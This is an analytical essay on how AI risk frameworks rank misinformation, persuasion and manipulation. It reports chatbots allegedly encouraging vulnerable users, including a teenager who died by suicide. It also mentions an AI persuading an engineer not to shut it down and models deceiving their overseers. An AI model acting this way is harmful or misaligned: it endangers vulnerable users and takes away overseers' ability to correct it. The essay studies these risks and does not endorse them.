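
Because the panel starts with society, it proposes a different remedy. It wants governments to pay less attention to individual pieces of content and more to the design of the systems that target and amplify them. One reason is that truth seems to make little difference to persuasion. The panel reports that between 15% and 40% of the claims made by models optimised for persuasion were probably misinformation, and that false claims persuaded people as well as true ones. Fact-checkers could therefore remove the false claims and still leave much of the persuasive effect in place.

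Organising a chapter around society does not mean the panel found societal harm to be worse than harm to individuals. The panel also describes deaths in the section on shared reality.

### Documented injuries

The documents have much better evidence of dangerous answers than of injuries caused by them. For false medical information, Weidinger and colleagues cite a test in which doctors and other practitioners asked a chatbot based on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should commit suicide, and the chatbot said yes. No real patient was involved, so the test is evidence of a dangerous answer but not of an injury. NIST says only that a false summary "could" cause a wrong diagnosis.

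The most serious real cases concern chatbots that agree with or encourage vulnerable people. The United Nations panel writes that sycophantic AI has been linked to severe mental health incidents, "including documented deaths". It cites lawsuits over self-harm and suicide among adults and minors, and testimony to the US Congress from a mother whose 14-year-old son died by suicide. By her account, he had told a companion chatbot about his severe distress, and it stayed in character, did not suggest professional help and encouraged him to join it in another reality.

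The deaths are documented, but in most of this evidence the chatbots' role in causing them is an allegation, and the panel uses the word "alleges" when it describes the lawsuits. In February 2026, five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues wrote that systematic studies were lacking and that there was no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. This is compatible with the panel's account, because a chatbot may have contributed to one person's death even if nobody has shown that chatbots increase the suicide rate.

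Company figures do not settle the question either. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania, or about 490,000 people by Bengio and colleagues' calculation. This figure includes people who would have been ill anyway. People with existing problems also tend to use AI more heavily, so a simple comparison of users and non-users would be misleading. Specialist chatbots, meanwhile, have produced small to moderate improvements in managing depression.

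It is also debatable whether these cases are misinformation. In the mother's account, the harm came from encouragement in a role-play and from a failure to offer help, not from a wrong fact like the one about the headache. Eliminating every factual error would not necessarily stop a chatbot from encouraging a desperate person. There may still have been some deception, because the chatbot did not identify itself as non-human. NIST mentions a model's false claim to be human in its section on confabulation.

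Injuries from plain factual errors are probably undercounted, because a patient who recovers from bad advice may never mention the chatbot and a doctor may not ask. The panel reports that over a billion people use conversational AI every week and that about one chatbot conversation in four relates to health or wellness. At a hypothetical rate of one injury per ten million users each week, about 100 people would be injured weekly, spread across so many hospitals that hardly any doctor would see two cases. A short list of known cases is therefore weak evidence that the harm is rare.

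### What studies of trust can show

Doctors and courts can investigate injuries, but a loss of public trust is harder to observe and even harder to attribute to AI. Weidinger and colleagues cite a 2020 study to show that misinformation can reduce trust in mainstream media. The study supports that link, but it predates the wide use of chatbots, so it can't be used to estimate how much language models have contributed.

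Bengio wrote in 2025 that there was limited evidence on the broader social effects of false information, whether or not it was meant to mislead and whether or not AI was involved. He also pointed out that trust in information could decline without any measurable change in people's beliefs about particular subjects. Most persuasion experiments measure those beliefs, so they could find no effect while trust was falling.

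Researchers can survey people about trust directly, but the answers are easy to misread. In a 2024 survey, a majority of Americans across the political spectrum were highly concerned about people using AI to create fake information about election candidates. This is evidence of worry, which people can feel about fakes they have only heard about. The worry itself may make them more suspicious of real information. Bengio adds that American attitudes may not represent those elsewhere.

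In one experiment that Bengio describes, nearly 99% of participants failed to identify AI-generated fake news at least once. This is a severe standard, because someone who correctly identifies four fakes out of five would still have about a 99% chance of missing at least one in a set of 20. It would be more useful to know the share of fakes that people missed and the share of genuine stories they wrongly rejected.

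The evidence from elections is also disputed. The United Nations panel writes that there are documented cases of deepfakes heavily influencing elections, but elsewhere it says that some experts associate recent cases with AI-enabled interference and others contest this. It also cites researchers who found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries in the year to July 2024, but that count does not measure the effect of deepfakes on voters' trust.

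A good study would follow the same people over several years, measure how much AI-generated content they saw, and test whether they still believed reliable sources. Such a study might still miss a general loss of trust. If everyone hears that any video could be fake, even people who have never seen a deepfake may become suspicious, leaving researchers with no unaffected group for comparison.

Bengio notes that people adjusted to image-editing software by changing how they judge which sources are credible, and they might do the same with AI. A survey taken during that adjustment could record a decline in trust that was partly healthy, because some of what people used to trust did not deserve it.

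This makes trust alone a poor measure of harm. Advice to doubt a chatbot's answers could protect the person with the headache, but people who doubt every source equally will also reject good medical advice. The panel's idea of epistemic erosion is more precise because it refers to the ability to tell true from false. A study could measure that ability by showing people true and false claims and checking whether they believe the true ones more.

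## How the documents express likelihood and importance

A taxonomy writer can put a harm in the right category without knowing how common or damaging it is. Classifying a falsehood mainly requires knowing where it came from, for instance whether someone meant to deceive. The writer needs to estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be in order to rank it against other risks, and must compare harms as different as a wrong diagnosis and a decline in public trust.

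The usual way to combine the two estimates is to multiply them:

R = p · m

Expected harm is p × m, where p is the probability of an event and m is the size of the harm if it happens. Suppose a chatbot's errors are certain to injure ten people next year, while a disinformation campaign has a 1% chance of starting a riot that injures 1,000. Both risks have an expected harm of ten injuries, so they rank equally on this measure, although one is a malfunction and the other is malicious use.

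The strength of the evidence for a harm is separate from its likelihood and importance, since a minor harm can be very well documented while a severe one is almost unstudied. The DeepMind paper and the International report discuss evidence in some detail and importance much less.

### DeepMind's two labels

Weidinger and colleagues label each risk "observed" or "anticipated" and use a standard sentence to explain each label. An observed risk is a well-documented problem that needs a mitigation strategy and tools for testing models against benchmarks of acceptability. An anticipated risk needs further analysis "to establish the likelihood and circumstances under which this is a significant concern". They label all three misinformation risks "observed" and all four malicious uses, including disinformation, "anticipated".

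The labels "observed" and "anticipated" describe how much was known in 2021, so they don't show that the DeepMind team considered misinformation the more serious problem. Under these definitions, a common but trivial error would be an observed risk, and a devastating attack would be an anticipated one if nobody had tried it yet.

The labels could still affect priorities in practice, because the recommended work differs by label. A laboratory that followed them would start reducing its models' false statements immediately, while still studying whether propagandists were likely to use the models.

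The team also seems to have applied a different standard of evidence in each area. They label the risk of leading users into unethical or illegal acts as observed because GPT-3 and other models did badly on tests of ethical judgement. In one test, GPT-3 did only marginally better than chance at matching virtues such as honesty to descriptions of behaviour, such as a woman returning the extra change a clerk had given her. No user did anything wrong as a result. The team labelled the risk of disinformation as anticipated, although they had at least comparable evidence for it, including a GPT-3 blog post that fooled readers.

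The paper apparently classified a misinformation risk as "observed" if models performed poorly, but it required evidence of people actually misusing models before it classified a malicious use risk that way. This is defensible, since malicious use requires a malicious user. But it means that "observed" in one area and "anticipated" in another do not necessarily reflect different amounts of evidence.

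Weidinger and colleagues did not count harm done with simpler software as observed either. In 2014 the publishers Springer and IEEE withdrew 120 computer-generated research papers that were full of fake references, but the taxonomy lists fraud as an anticipated risk. In a section labelled anticipated, they even write that the risk of false majority opinions "has already manifested". The labels most likely refer specifically to harm from language models. When the team changed disinformation to an observed risk in 2022, they were updating their view of the evidence, which does not imply that they thought disinformation had become more harmful.

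The paper's closing discussion is organised around where risks originate, how to mitigate them and what organisations are responsible for, and it does not rank the risks by importance. Its closest guidance on priorities is a warning to keep all the risks in view, because reducing one can make another worse. For example, a filter for toxic language can lower a model's performance for some social groups. Weidinger and colleagues list frameworks for assessing risk among the directions for future research. Their guide for readers does not rank the risks either, and encourages people who work on language models to concentrate on those closest to their own work.

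### NIST's definition of risk

NIST defines risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. This is the same idea as the formula above, although NIST does not say to multiply the two. It then describes 12 risks without giving a probability, a magnitude or a score for any of them.

NIST says scoring is hard partly because some risks are still unknown. Known risks can also be difficult to estimate, it says, because generative AI has so many users and uses, outsiders can seldom see the training data, and the science of measuring AI is immature. A single score for confabulation would have to cover both a hospital summarising patient records and a student looking for ideas for a poem.

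NIST leaves the ranking of risks to the organisations that use its Profile, so a newspaper and a software company could both follow its advice and arrive at different rankings. It says organisations may wish to allocate resources according to the severity and likelihood of harm, and suggests that they keep an up-to-date hierarchy of risks. It also suggests that they identify harms such as misinformation, disinformation and deepfakes, "rank risks based on their likelihood and potential impact", and work out how well tools for tracing content would address them.

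A few of the actions NIST advises suggest that it thought false information could be serious enough to stop a project. NIST advises organisations to plan how they would halt the development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk. It links this action to three of its 12 risks: CBRN information (which includes help with making weapons of mass destruction), information security and information integrity. It also advises organisations to reconsider how much risk they will tolerate, and here it mentions threats to public information, including effects on democratic processes. NIST links confabulation to neither of these actions, but does link it to one on setting minimum standards that a system must meet before release. These actions do not show whether NIST considered false information more serious than, say, a privacy leak.

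### What NIST's action tags measure

Most of the Profile consists of tables of suggested actions, and NIST tags each action with the risks it addresses. The number of tags a risk receives may not reflect its importance. The table below gives hand counts of the tags on the first 180 actions, which cover three of the framework's four functions (Govern, Map and Measure) and the start of the fourth (Manage). An action with three tags adds one to each of three rows, and variant spellings of a risk's name count as the same risk.

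| Risk | Actions with this tag |
|---|---|
| Information integrity | 63 |
| Human-AI configuration | 50 |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | 50 |
| Information security | 43 |
| Value chain and component integration | 30 |
| CBRN information | 28 |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | 28 |
| Data privacy | 26 |
| Intellectual property | 25 |
| Confabulation | 14 |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | 13 |
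| Environmental impacts | 4 |

Information integrity ranks first by a clear margin, with more than a third of the actions and over twice as many as CBRN information. Confabulation has among the fewest.

NIST tagged 63 actions with information integrity and only four with environmental impacts, mainly because of how it chose the actions. Its public working group considered only four topics, which were governance, content provenance, testing before deployment, and disclosure of incidents. Content provenance is the record of where a piece of content came from and how people have changed it. Methods for keeping this record include watermarks and cryptographic signatures. Of the 63 information integrity actions, 31 mention provenance by name and another nine mention the origin, lineage or transparency of content. If the working group had chosen energy use as one of its four topics, environmental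 impacts would probably have had far more actions.

The working group's choice of topics affects even the part of NIST's framework that is explicitly about priorities. Nine actions appear under a heading about measuring "the most significant AI risks" first. Six of them have the information integrity tag, and most of those six concern provenance. A reader could easily take this as NIST's judgment of which risk is most significant.

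NIST's tags are also inconsistent. One action has a tag for civil rights violations, which is not among the 12 risks. An action that recommends checking output for potential misinformation has no information integrity tag. One that recommends comparing a system's output with known facts has only that tag, although the comparison would be an obvious way to detect confabulation. The gap between 63 and 14 therefore exaggerates the difference in attention.

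The number of actions would be a poor measure of importance even if the tags were perfect. Some risks need many small precautions, while others can be greatly reduced by a single decision, such as not releasing a model.

### How the International report grades evidence

According to Bengio and colleagues, the governments at the Bletchley summit wanted the International report so that institutions could act "in proportion to" the severity and likelihood of the risks. The report describes what researchers have established about each risk and where evidence is missing, but it does not rate the risks on a common scale for either severity or likelihood.

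They write that scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, but that systematic data on their prevalence and severity "remains limited". This separates whether a harm happens at all, how often it happens and how bad it is, which a label like "observed" does not. A few dozen solid cases can show that fraudsters use AI, but a government deciding how much to spend on prevention also needs to know how common and how severe the fraud is.

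The wording on attempts to manipulate public opinion changed between editions. In 2025 Bengio reported that there was no scientific consensus on their expected impact. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues began their summary of influence and manipulation with the finding that in experimental settings "AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content". They added elsewhere that evidence of widespread manipulation outside experiments is limited.

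The 2025 statement is about whether experts agree on what will happen to society, and the 2026 statement is about what happened to people in studies. Both could be true in the same year, so the 2026 statement is not a higher risk rating.

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting choice for governments an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, the harm may already have happened. How much evidence a government should demand depends on how bad the harm could be. Several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Few people would shut down a chatbot because tests could not rule out a wrong answer about traffic rules, since the potential harm is much smaller.

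The report's structure gives little indication of how the risks rank. In the 2025 edition, the chapter on manipulating public opinion takes up about five pages and the one on reliability about four. The longest chapter in the risk section, at 11 pages, is on the environment, a subject the 2026 edition dropped. The 2026 edition opens with a list of seven developments since the previous one, with entries on biological weapons and cyberattacks but none on manipulation. Because the list covers only changes, it would leave out a large risk that had stayed the same.

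Bengio explains in his foreword that the 2026 edition has a narrower scope because uncertainty about risks at the frontier of AI is high, which makes careful analysis of them especially valuable. He also wanted to avoid duplicating the work of the United Nations panel. The narrower scope therefore does not imply that the risks the report still covers are the worst.

### A survey of likelihood and impact

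In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 118 AI experts and 396 registered US voters to each rate 18 scenarios in random order for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). Participants estimated the likelihood that each scenario would happen "in the next decade or two", from 0% to 100%, and then rated its impact as negligible, minor, moderate, major or catastrophic.

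Two of the scenarios concern falsehood. "Knowledge deterioration" is a society's inability to determine what information is true or reliable, which might happen if people blindly trust AI systems that make things up. "Information warfare" is an adversary's use of AI to destabilise a society, for example with deepfakes. The researchers class the first as an accident risk and the second as a geopolitical risk, so they also sort falsehoods largely by intent.

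Accident risks are described as medium in both likelihood and impact, as are economic risks. Existential risks, such as human extinction, were rated much less likely but more severe. The description of accident risks covers the whole class, which also includes failures of safety systems such as self-driving cars, so it is only a rough guide to how people rated the loss of reliable knowledge. Voters gave higher ratings than experts for both likelihood and impact across the 18 scenarios, but the two groups ranked the risks similarly.

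The participants' answers also suggest that intent mattered less to them than it does to taxonomy writers. Among both experts and voters, people who rated information warfare high in likelihood or impact tended to rate the collapse of the information ecosystem (apparently the researchers' other name for knowledge deterioration) high on the same measure.

The survey measured likelihood and impact, the two parts of NIST's definition of risk, but multiplying them would give an unreliable ranking because of the impact scale. Its labels are evenly spaced from 0 to 100, with "moderate" at 50 and "catastrophic" at 100, so nobody could rate extinction as more than twice as bad as a moderate harm. If someone gives knowledge deterioration a 60% likelihood and a moderate impact, and extinction a 5% likelihood and a catastrophic impact, the products are 30 and 5, and knowledge deterioration ranks far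 higher. If the same person thinks extinction is a thousand times worse than a moderate harm, weighting the impacts that way would reverse the order.

The questions about knowledge deterioration also describe different outcomes. Participants estimated the likelihood of a collective inability to tell what is true, but they rated the impact of "a gradual distortion of knowledge", which is milder. Multiplying the answers would therefore combine the probability of one event with the severity of another.

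The samples also have limits. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed about 8,000 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and only 120 (1.5%) agreed to take part. They acknowledge that unusually worried or unusually relaxed experts may have been more likely to reply. Knowing how to build AI systems also does not necessarily make these experts good judges of how the public decides what to believe. The researchers had to weight the voters' answers heavily to match the electorate, and after they corrected for this, the 396 voters provided about as much information as 141 people chosen at random.

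Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that governments should balance their efforts across all the classes of risk, because both groups worried about immediate and distant dangers alike.

### The World Economic Forum's rankings

The best-known ranking that includes misinformation is in the World Economic Forum's annual *Global Risks Report*, which is not specific to AI. For the report's survey, experts from business, government, universities and other organisations rate the severity of more than 30 risks, including wars, natural disasters and economic crises, over the next two years and the next ten. "Misinformation and disinformation" came first on the two-year list in 2024 and 2025, and second in 2026, behind geoeconomic confrontation. On the ten-year list it was fifth in 2024 and 2025, below several environmental risks.

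The two-year list in the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report ranks risks by severity alone, so a risk can top it even if survey participants consider other risks more probable. For the 2024 edition, the Forum also asked participants which risks were most likely to cause a global crisis that year. Extreme weather came first, and AI-generated misinformation and disinformation came second.

The Forum's definition also makes a high rating more likely because it describes false information that spreads widely and significantly shifts public opinion towards distrust in facts and authority. Participants therefore rate how severe misinformation is when it has these effects, but the main dispute is whether it usually has them. The category includes deliberate and accidental falsehoods, made with or without AI, so its ranking cannot be used to compare a chatbot's errors with a propagandist's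 lies.

Risks on the list can cause one another, so respondents may count different effects when they rate misinformation. Someone who believes that propaganda leads to political polarisation and war may include those consequences, and then rate polarisation and war separately. Someone else may count only the direct effects. The survey averages both kinds of answer.

Critics of these rankings also question why people worry about misinformation. Sacha Altay, a co-author of the sceptical article on generative AI and misinformation, and Alberto Acerbi ran small surveys in the UK and the US for *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible* (2023). The best predictor of how dangerous respondents considered misinformation was how much more vulnerable they thought other people were than themselves. Altay and Acerbi did not survey the Forum's participants, and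 people who think others are gullible may be right. But if experts reason in the same way, a high ranking may partly reflect their low opinion of the public's judgement. To find out whether that opinion is correct, researchers would have to measure how often people believe false claims and what they do as a result.

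## Whether misinformation counts as a catastrophic risk

A false statement can cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death or lasting collapse, only through what people believe and then do, whereas an engineered virus could cause one directly. Anyone who calls misinformation a catastrophic risk therefore has to explain how false beliefs could do so much damage. The DeepMind paper and NIST's Profile don't include such an explanation, and both leave out many of the risks that misinformation would have to be compared with.

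### What DeepMind and NIST excluded

Weidinger and colleagues exclude risks that they expect to depend on capabilities several years away, and risks from superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in a 2014 book as intelligence far beyond that of humans. For some of these long-term risks, they refer readers to the literature on existential risk. Their paper therefore can't show whether misinformation is less dangerous than a superintelligent system that escapes human control.

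The first exclusion is also out of date. The DeepMind team finished writing in summer 2021, so "several years in the future" probably covers some of the models people use now. If the team left out a very persuasive chatbot because nobody could build one yet, the omission doesn't indicate how dangerous one would be today.

NIST limits its Profile to risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" and leaves out speculative risks from more advanced systems. But it makes a partial exception for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The section on these weapons opens with "In the future", and says that some capabilities it describes are beyond existing tools. It also cites research in which language models gave would-be attackers minimal help beyond what a search engine offers. Executive Order 14110 had singled out these weapons, which may explain the exception.

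NIST speculates much less about information integrity. Its only remark about the future is that models trained on new kinds of data could enable additional disinformation threats. The contrast between the two sections, with a possible weapon of mass destruction in one and a brief fall in the stock market in the other, comes partly from how far ahead NIST looked in each.

### Severe harm in the International report

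The International report has no comparable exclusion. Bengio and colleagues say that some of the emerging risks they cover are uncertain "but could be severe if they materialise", so they could have presented manipulation as a possible catastrophe.

The report's clearest case of extreme and irreversible harm is loss of control, which some experts think could end in human extinction. Biological weapons are the other obvious candidate. The summary of influence and manipulation covers how effective AI-generated content is compared with human writing, not how much harm it could do. In the executive summary of his 2025 edition, Bengio listed large effects on the labour market, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control as risks for which evidence was gradually emerging, but he did not include manipulation of public opinion.

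The governments that commissioned the report came closer to treating misinformation as a catastrophic risk. In the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, they wrote that they were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and cases where frontier AI might amplify risks such as disinformation. Their next sentence warned of potential for catastrophic harm. They listed disinformation alongside dangers that clearly could be catastrophic, but did not claim that it could be catastrophic on its own. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues described the declaration's frontier risks as misuse, control and cybersecurity, and left out disinformation.

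In the 2025 edition, Bengio also includes persuasion among the capabilities that could help an AI system undermine human control. For example, a system might persuade an engineer not to shut it down. The resulting catastrophe would come from the uncontrolled system and might require deceiving only one person, whereas the argument that misinformation itself is catastrophic usually concerns the beliefs of a whole society.

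### Epistemic security

The DeepMind paper cites *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, a 2020 report by Elizabeth Seger and co-authors. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, published it. Seger and her co-authors call a society epistemically secure if it can reliably protect the processes by which people produce, share, acquire and assess reliable information. They are mainly interested in whether a society can make informed decisions and act together in a crisis such as a pandemic.

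Seger and her co-authors discuss both "adversaries", who damage these processes deliberately, and "blunderers", who do so by accident. The distinction resembles the one between disinformation and misinformation, but both groups can leave a society unable to act. They also discuss scarce attention. People may miss an accurate warning because they are reading something else, even if nothing they read is false.

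Their report is about information technology in general, and it came out before chatbots were widely used. An argument that AI-generated falsehood is a catastrophic risk needs four premises:

1. AI can produce persuasive falsehoods at scale.
2. Those falsehoods change what many people believe.
3. The damage to shared knowledge prevents a society from making or carrying out collective decisions.
4. In a crisis, that failure can cause a catastrophe.

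Experiments support the claim that AI can write persuasive falsehoods. The best objection to counting misinformation as a catastrophic risk is that everyone has access to similar tools, so competing messages might largely cancel out. A health agency can use a chatbot to answer rumours, and in an experiment by Costello and co-authors, GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories.

However, propagandists have an advantage in this competition because, unlike health agencies, they don't have to wait for the facts. Even if neither side wins and no single lie dominates, people who hear many confident, contradictory answers may stop trusting any of them, which could leave no source that most people accept.

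### How many people have to believe it

It is less clear that AI changes beliefs on a large scale. Unlike voters, participants in persuasion experiments have agreed to pay attention. Hugo Mercier, another co-author of *Misinformation Reloaded?*, argues in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are fairly good at deciding whom to trust. In his view, people often accept false claims because they justify something people already wanted to do. If he is right, a false story may change what people say much more than what they do.

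The strongest reply is that a collective effort can fail because of a minority. Vaccination is a good example because the size of that minority can be calculated. Let R be the number of people whom each infected person would infect if nobody were immune, and let s be the share of people who refuse a perfectly effective vaccine. Vaccination alone cannot stop the disease from spreading if

s > 1/R

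If R is 5, the campaign fails once more than 20% of people refuse. If 15% would have refused anyway, false stories have to persuade only slightly more than another 5%. If R is 2, more than half the population would have to refuse for the campaign to fail. The formula assumes that people mix evenly and that nobody has immunity from an earlier infection.

Five percent of a large country is still millions of people, so the objection still has some force. The vaccine would also protect those who took it. But the example shows that an average effect on beliefs can be misleading, because a small average change may be harmless when 60% of people need to cooperate and serious when 80% do.

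### Whether false beliefs block decisions

Critics of the third premise can point out that voters in every democracy have always been wrong about many basic facts, and their governments have still fought wars and carried out vaccination campaigns. Officials make most decisions, and they can consult experts.

That works as long as people accept what officials decide. A government can order an evacuation, but it can't forcibly remove most residents. Decisions like this matter most for epistemic security because they depend on people believing the warning and choosing to cooperate.

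A harder objection is that the causation may run the other way. People in a divided society may look for false stories because they already distrust each other. If so, removing the stories would do little to help them cooperate. Existing studies of public trust can't separate these explanations, so this premise is the most uncertain of the four.

The last premise is easier to support. Delay is a more common result than complete paralysis, and people may change their minds when they see the danger, but some crises kill many people before that happens. Researchers at Brown University, Microsoft and other institutions estimated in 2022 that about 319,000 Americans who died of COVID-19 between January 2021 and April 2022 could have survived if every adult had been vaccinated.

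False beliefs were only one reason people were unvaccinated. Some had poor access to healthcare, and others thought they were in little danger. But if falsehoods accounted for only 5% of those deaths, a figure used here as an illustration and not an estimate, they would have caused about 16,000. The deaths occurred before most people had used a chatbot, so they support the claim that a failed response can cause many deaths but give no evidence about AI.

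### A cause of catastrophe or a risk factor

The four premises do not require misinformation to start the crisis. They require it to make a society worse at responding to one. Let c be the probability of a crisis over some period. Let f₀ be the probability that the society would fail to prevent a catastrophe without AI-generated falsehoods, and f₁ the probability with them. The added probability of a catastrophe is

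c · (f₁ − f₀)

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a severe pandemic in the next decade, and falsehoods raise the chance of a failed response from 20% to 25%. Falsehoods then add half a percentage point, or 1 in 200, to the probability of a catastrophe. If they raise the chance of failure by only a tenth of a percentage point, they add 1 in 10,000. All these values are invented. Nobody has measured how much falsehoods raise the chance of a failed response, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on that increase.

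In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses "risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself, and gives war between great powers as an example. Misinformation seems to fit this description better than that of a separate disaster. It could weaken the response to a pandemic, a war or an AI accident, so its total effect could be large even if its effect on each is small.

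If a taxonomy lists a factor that contributes to disasters alongside the disasters themselves, anyone who adds up the deaths will count some of them twice. A taxonomy can avoid this by classifying misinformation as a societal harm and noting that it may make catastrophes more likely.

### Two papers from 2023

Some researchers define extreme harm in a way that could include damage to public knowledge, even if nobody dies. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Toby Shevlane and co-authors from Google DeepMind and several other organisations counted harm as extreme if it caused tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or severe disruption to the social and political order. They gave a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse as one example of such disruption.

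"Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" listed persuasion and manipulation among nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for, including the ability to make people believe falsehoods and to convince them to do things they otherwise would not. NIST links to the paper in its discussion of hacking but not in its section on information integrity.

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside listed persuasive AI under malicious use in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), alongside bioterrorism and the concentration of power. They warned that AI could flood society with lies tailored to individuals and exploit the trust people develop in chatbots.

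They were also concerned that a few governments or companies could control the AI systems that people rely on for information. The objection about competing messages would then no longer apply, because people would have no independent source to compare with the official one. This control might also last, since a government that controls what its citizens learn can hide evidence of its own mistakes. Such an outcome is closer to the "lasting collapse" part of the definition of catastrophe than to mass death.

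Neither paper estimated how likely these outcomes were. They identified dangers that deserved testing or prevention, and did not rank persuasion against bioterrorism.

### Frameworks with a threshold for severe harm

AI companies have since written frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The frameworks are useful here because a company writing one usually has to decide how bad a harm must be before it tests for that harm or delays a release.

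The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, released in December 2023, tracked persuasion, but the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), removed it. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later compliance document, covers both the EU Code and a Californian law on frontier AI.

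| Framework | What counts as severe | Persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, or death or severe harm to many people | One of four tracked categories |
| OpenAI, second Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Not tracked |
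| EU Code, July 2025 | Significant impact on the EU market because of a model's reach or its effects on health, safety, rights or society | One of four named systemic risks in EU law |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A critical capability level |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage from one incident | One of four categories, with no risk tiers |

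### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rated persuasion, cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy on a scale from "low" to "critical". A model rated "medium" for persuasion could write about as persuasively as an ordinary person, and one rated "critical" could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" when the company stopped evaluating persuasion under the framework.

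OpenAI gave three main reasons. It already prohibited people from using its products to manipulate political views, and it investigated influence operations. It thought that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", such as standards and laws for tracing where content came from. And it said that persuasion did not meet the criteria for inclusion. The framework now has five criteria for a tracked category:

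- *Plausible*: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: the harm could reach the threshold of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- *Net new*: nobody could cause the same harm with the tools of 2021, at the same scale and cost.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

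OpenAI does not say which of these criteria persuasion fails. Persuasion may be severe enough, since the vaccination example suggests that false beliefs could contribute to thousands of deaths. The "net new" criterion is harder to meet because people refused vaccines before chatbots existed. But that criterion also covers cost, and one person with a language model could hold a million separate conversations for far less money than in 2021.

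Measurement is a more serious problem. A laboratory can test whether a conversation changes a participant's opinion, but it can't easily test whether a campaign would reach millions of people or change how they behave in a crisis. A model's score on a laboratory test might therefore be a poor guide to the harm it could do.

The fifth criterion probably rules out most of the epistemic security argument, because public trust declines slowly and a society may be able to restore it. OpenAI could track a sudden harm that killed 5,000 people and leave out a slow one that killed 50,000 over ten years. The criterion can be sensible for a company deciding what to test before it releases a model, since the company may be able to correct a slow harm afterwards, but it would be a poor way to rank harms by importance.

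The criteria also affect risks whose severity nobody doubts. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories to its "research categories", partly because it can't fully study nuclear weapons without classified information. To qualify as a research category, a risk only needs the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm.

Persuasion is not even a research category, and OpenAI doesn't separately explain why. Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the removal for this reason in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He thought including persuasion had been one of the first version's strengths, and that other companies' frameworks should have included it too. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, took a different view, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

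OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, even though its harm would be indirect, because it could create new risks faster than people can control them. A defender of the old framework could argue that OpenAI should track persuasion too, since it might weaken a society's response to many dangers. OpenAI's best reply would be that it can measure how much a model speeds up OpenAI's researchers, but nobody has a similar measure of a model's effect on public knowledge.

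Some forms of deception remain in the second version under other names. The research category for long-range autonomy mentions social engineering, or tricking people into giving access or information. Another research category covers models that undermine their safeguards, for instance by deceiving the people or systems overseeing them. OpenAI therefore still considers deception as a step towards a cyberattack or a loss of control, but it no longer tracks persuasion as a separate source of severe harm.

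OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, connected the rewrite with the cyber capabilities of Astra, a new OpenAI model. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* in September. Its safety posts from 7 October to 9 November do not include a replacement.

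OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and includes its rule against political manipulation. NDTV's *OpenAI Rewrites Rulebook, 5 Core Values, Human Intent To Lead New Models* reports that honesty and human agency are among the five values in the October 2026 version. OpenAI wants its models to help users make their own decisions, but it acknowledges that current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. Such rules can reduce manipulation even if no one has decided whether it could be catastrophic.

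### Harmful manipulation at Google DeepMind and in the EU

Google DeepMind went in the opposite direction five months after OpenAI's change, introducing a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. A critical capability level is a level of ability at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. This one covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". Winsome Marketing reprints the definition but attributes it to OpenAI.

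Google DeepMind said that the new level built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. The definition avoids some of the difficulties with OpenAI's criteria, because the harm does not have to be sudden and the company can test particular situations instead of measuring public knowledge as a whole. But someone still has to judge which situations are high-stakes and how much harm is "severe".

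The EU Code names four systemic risks under EU law: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

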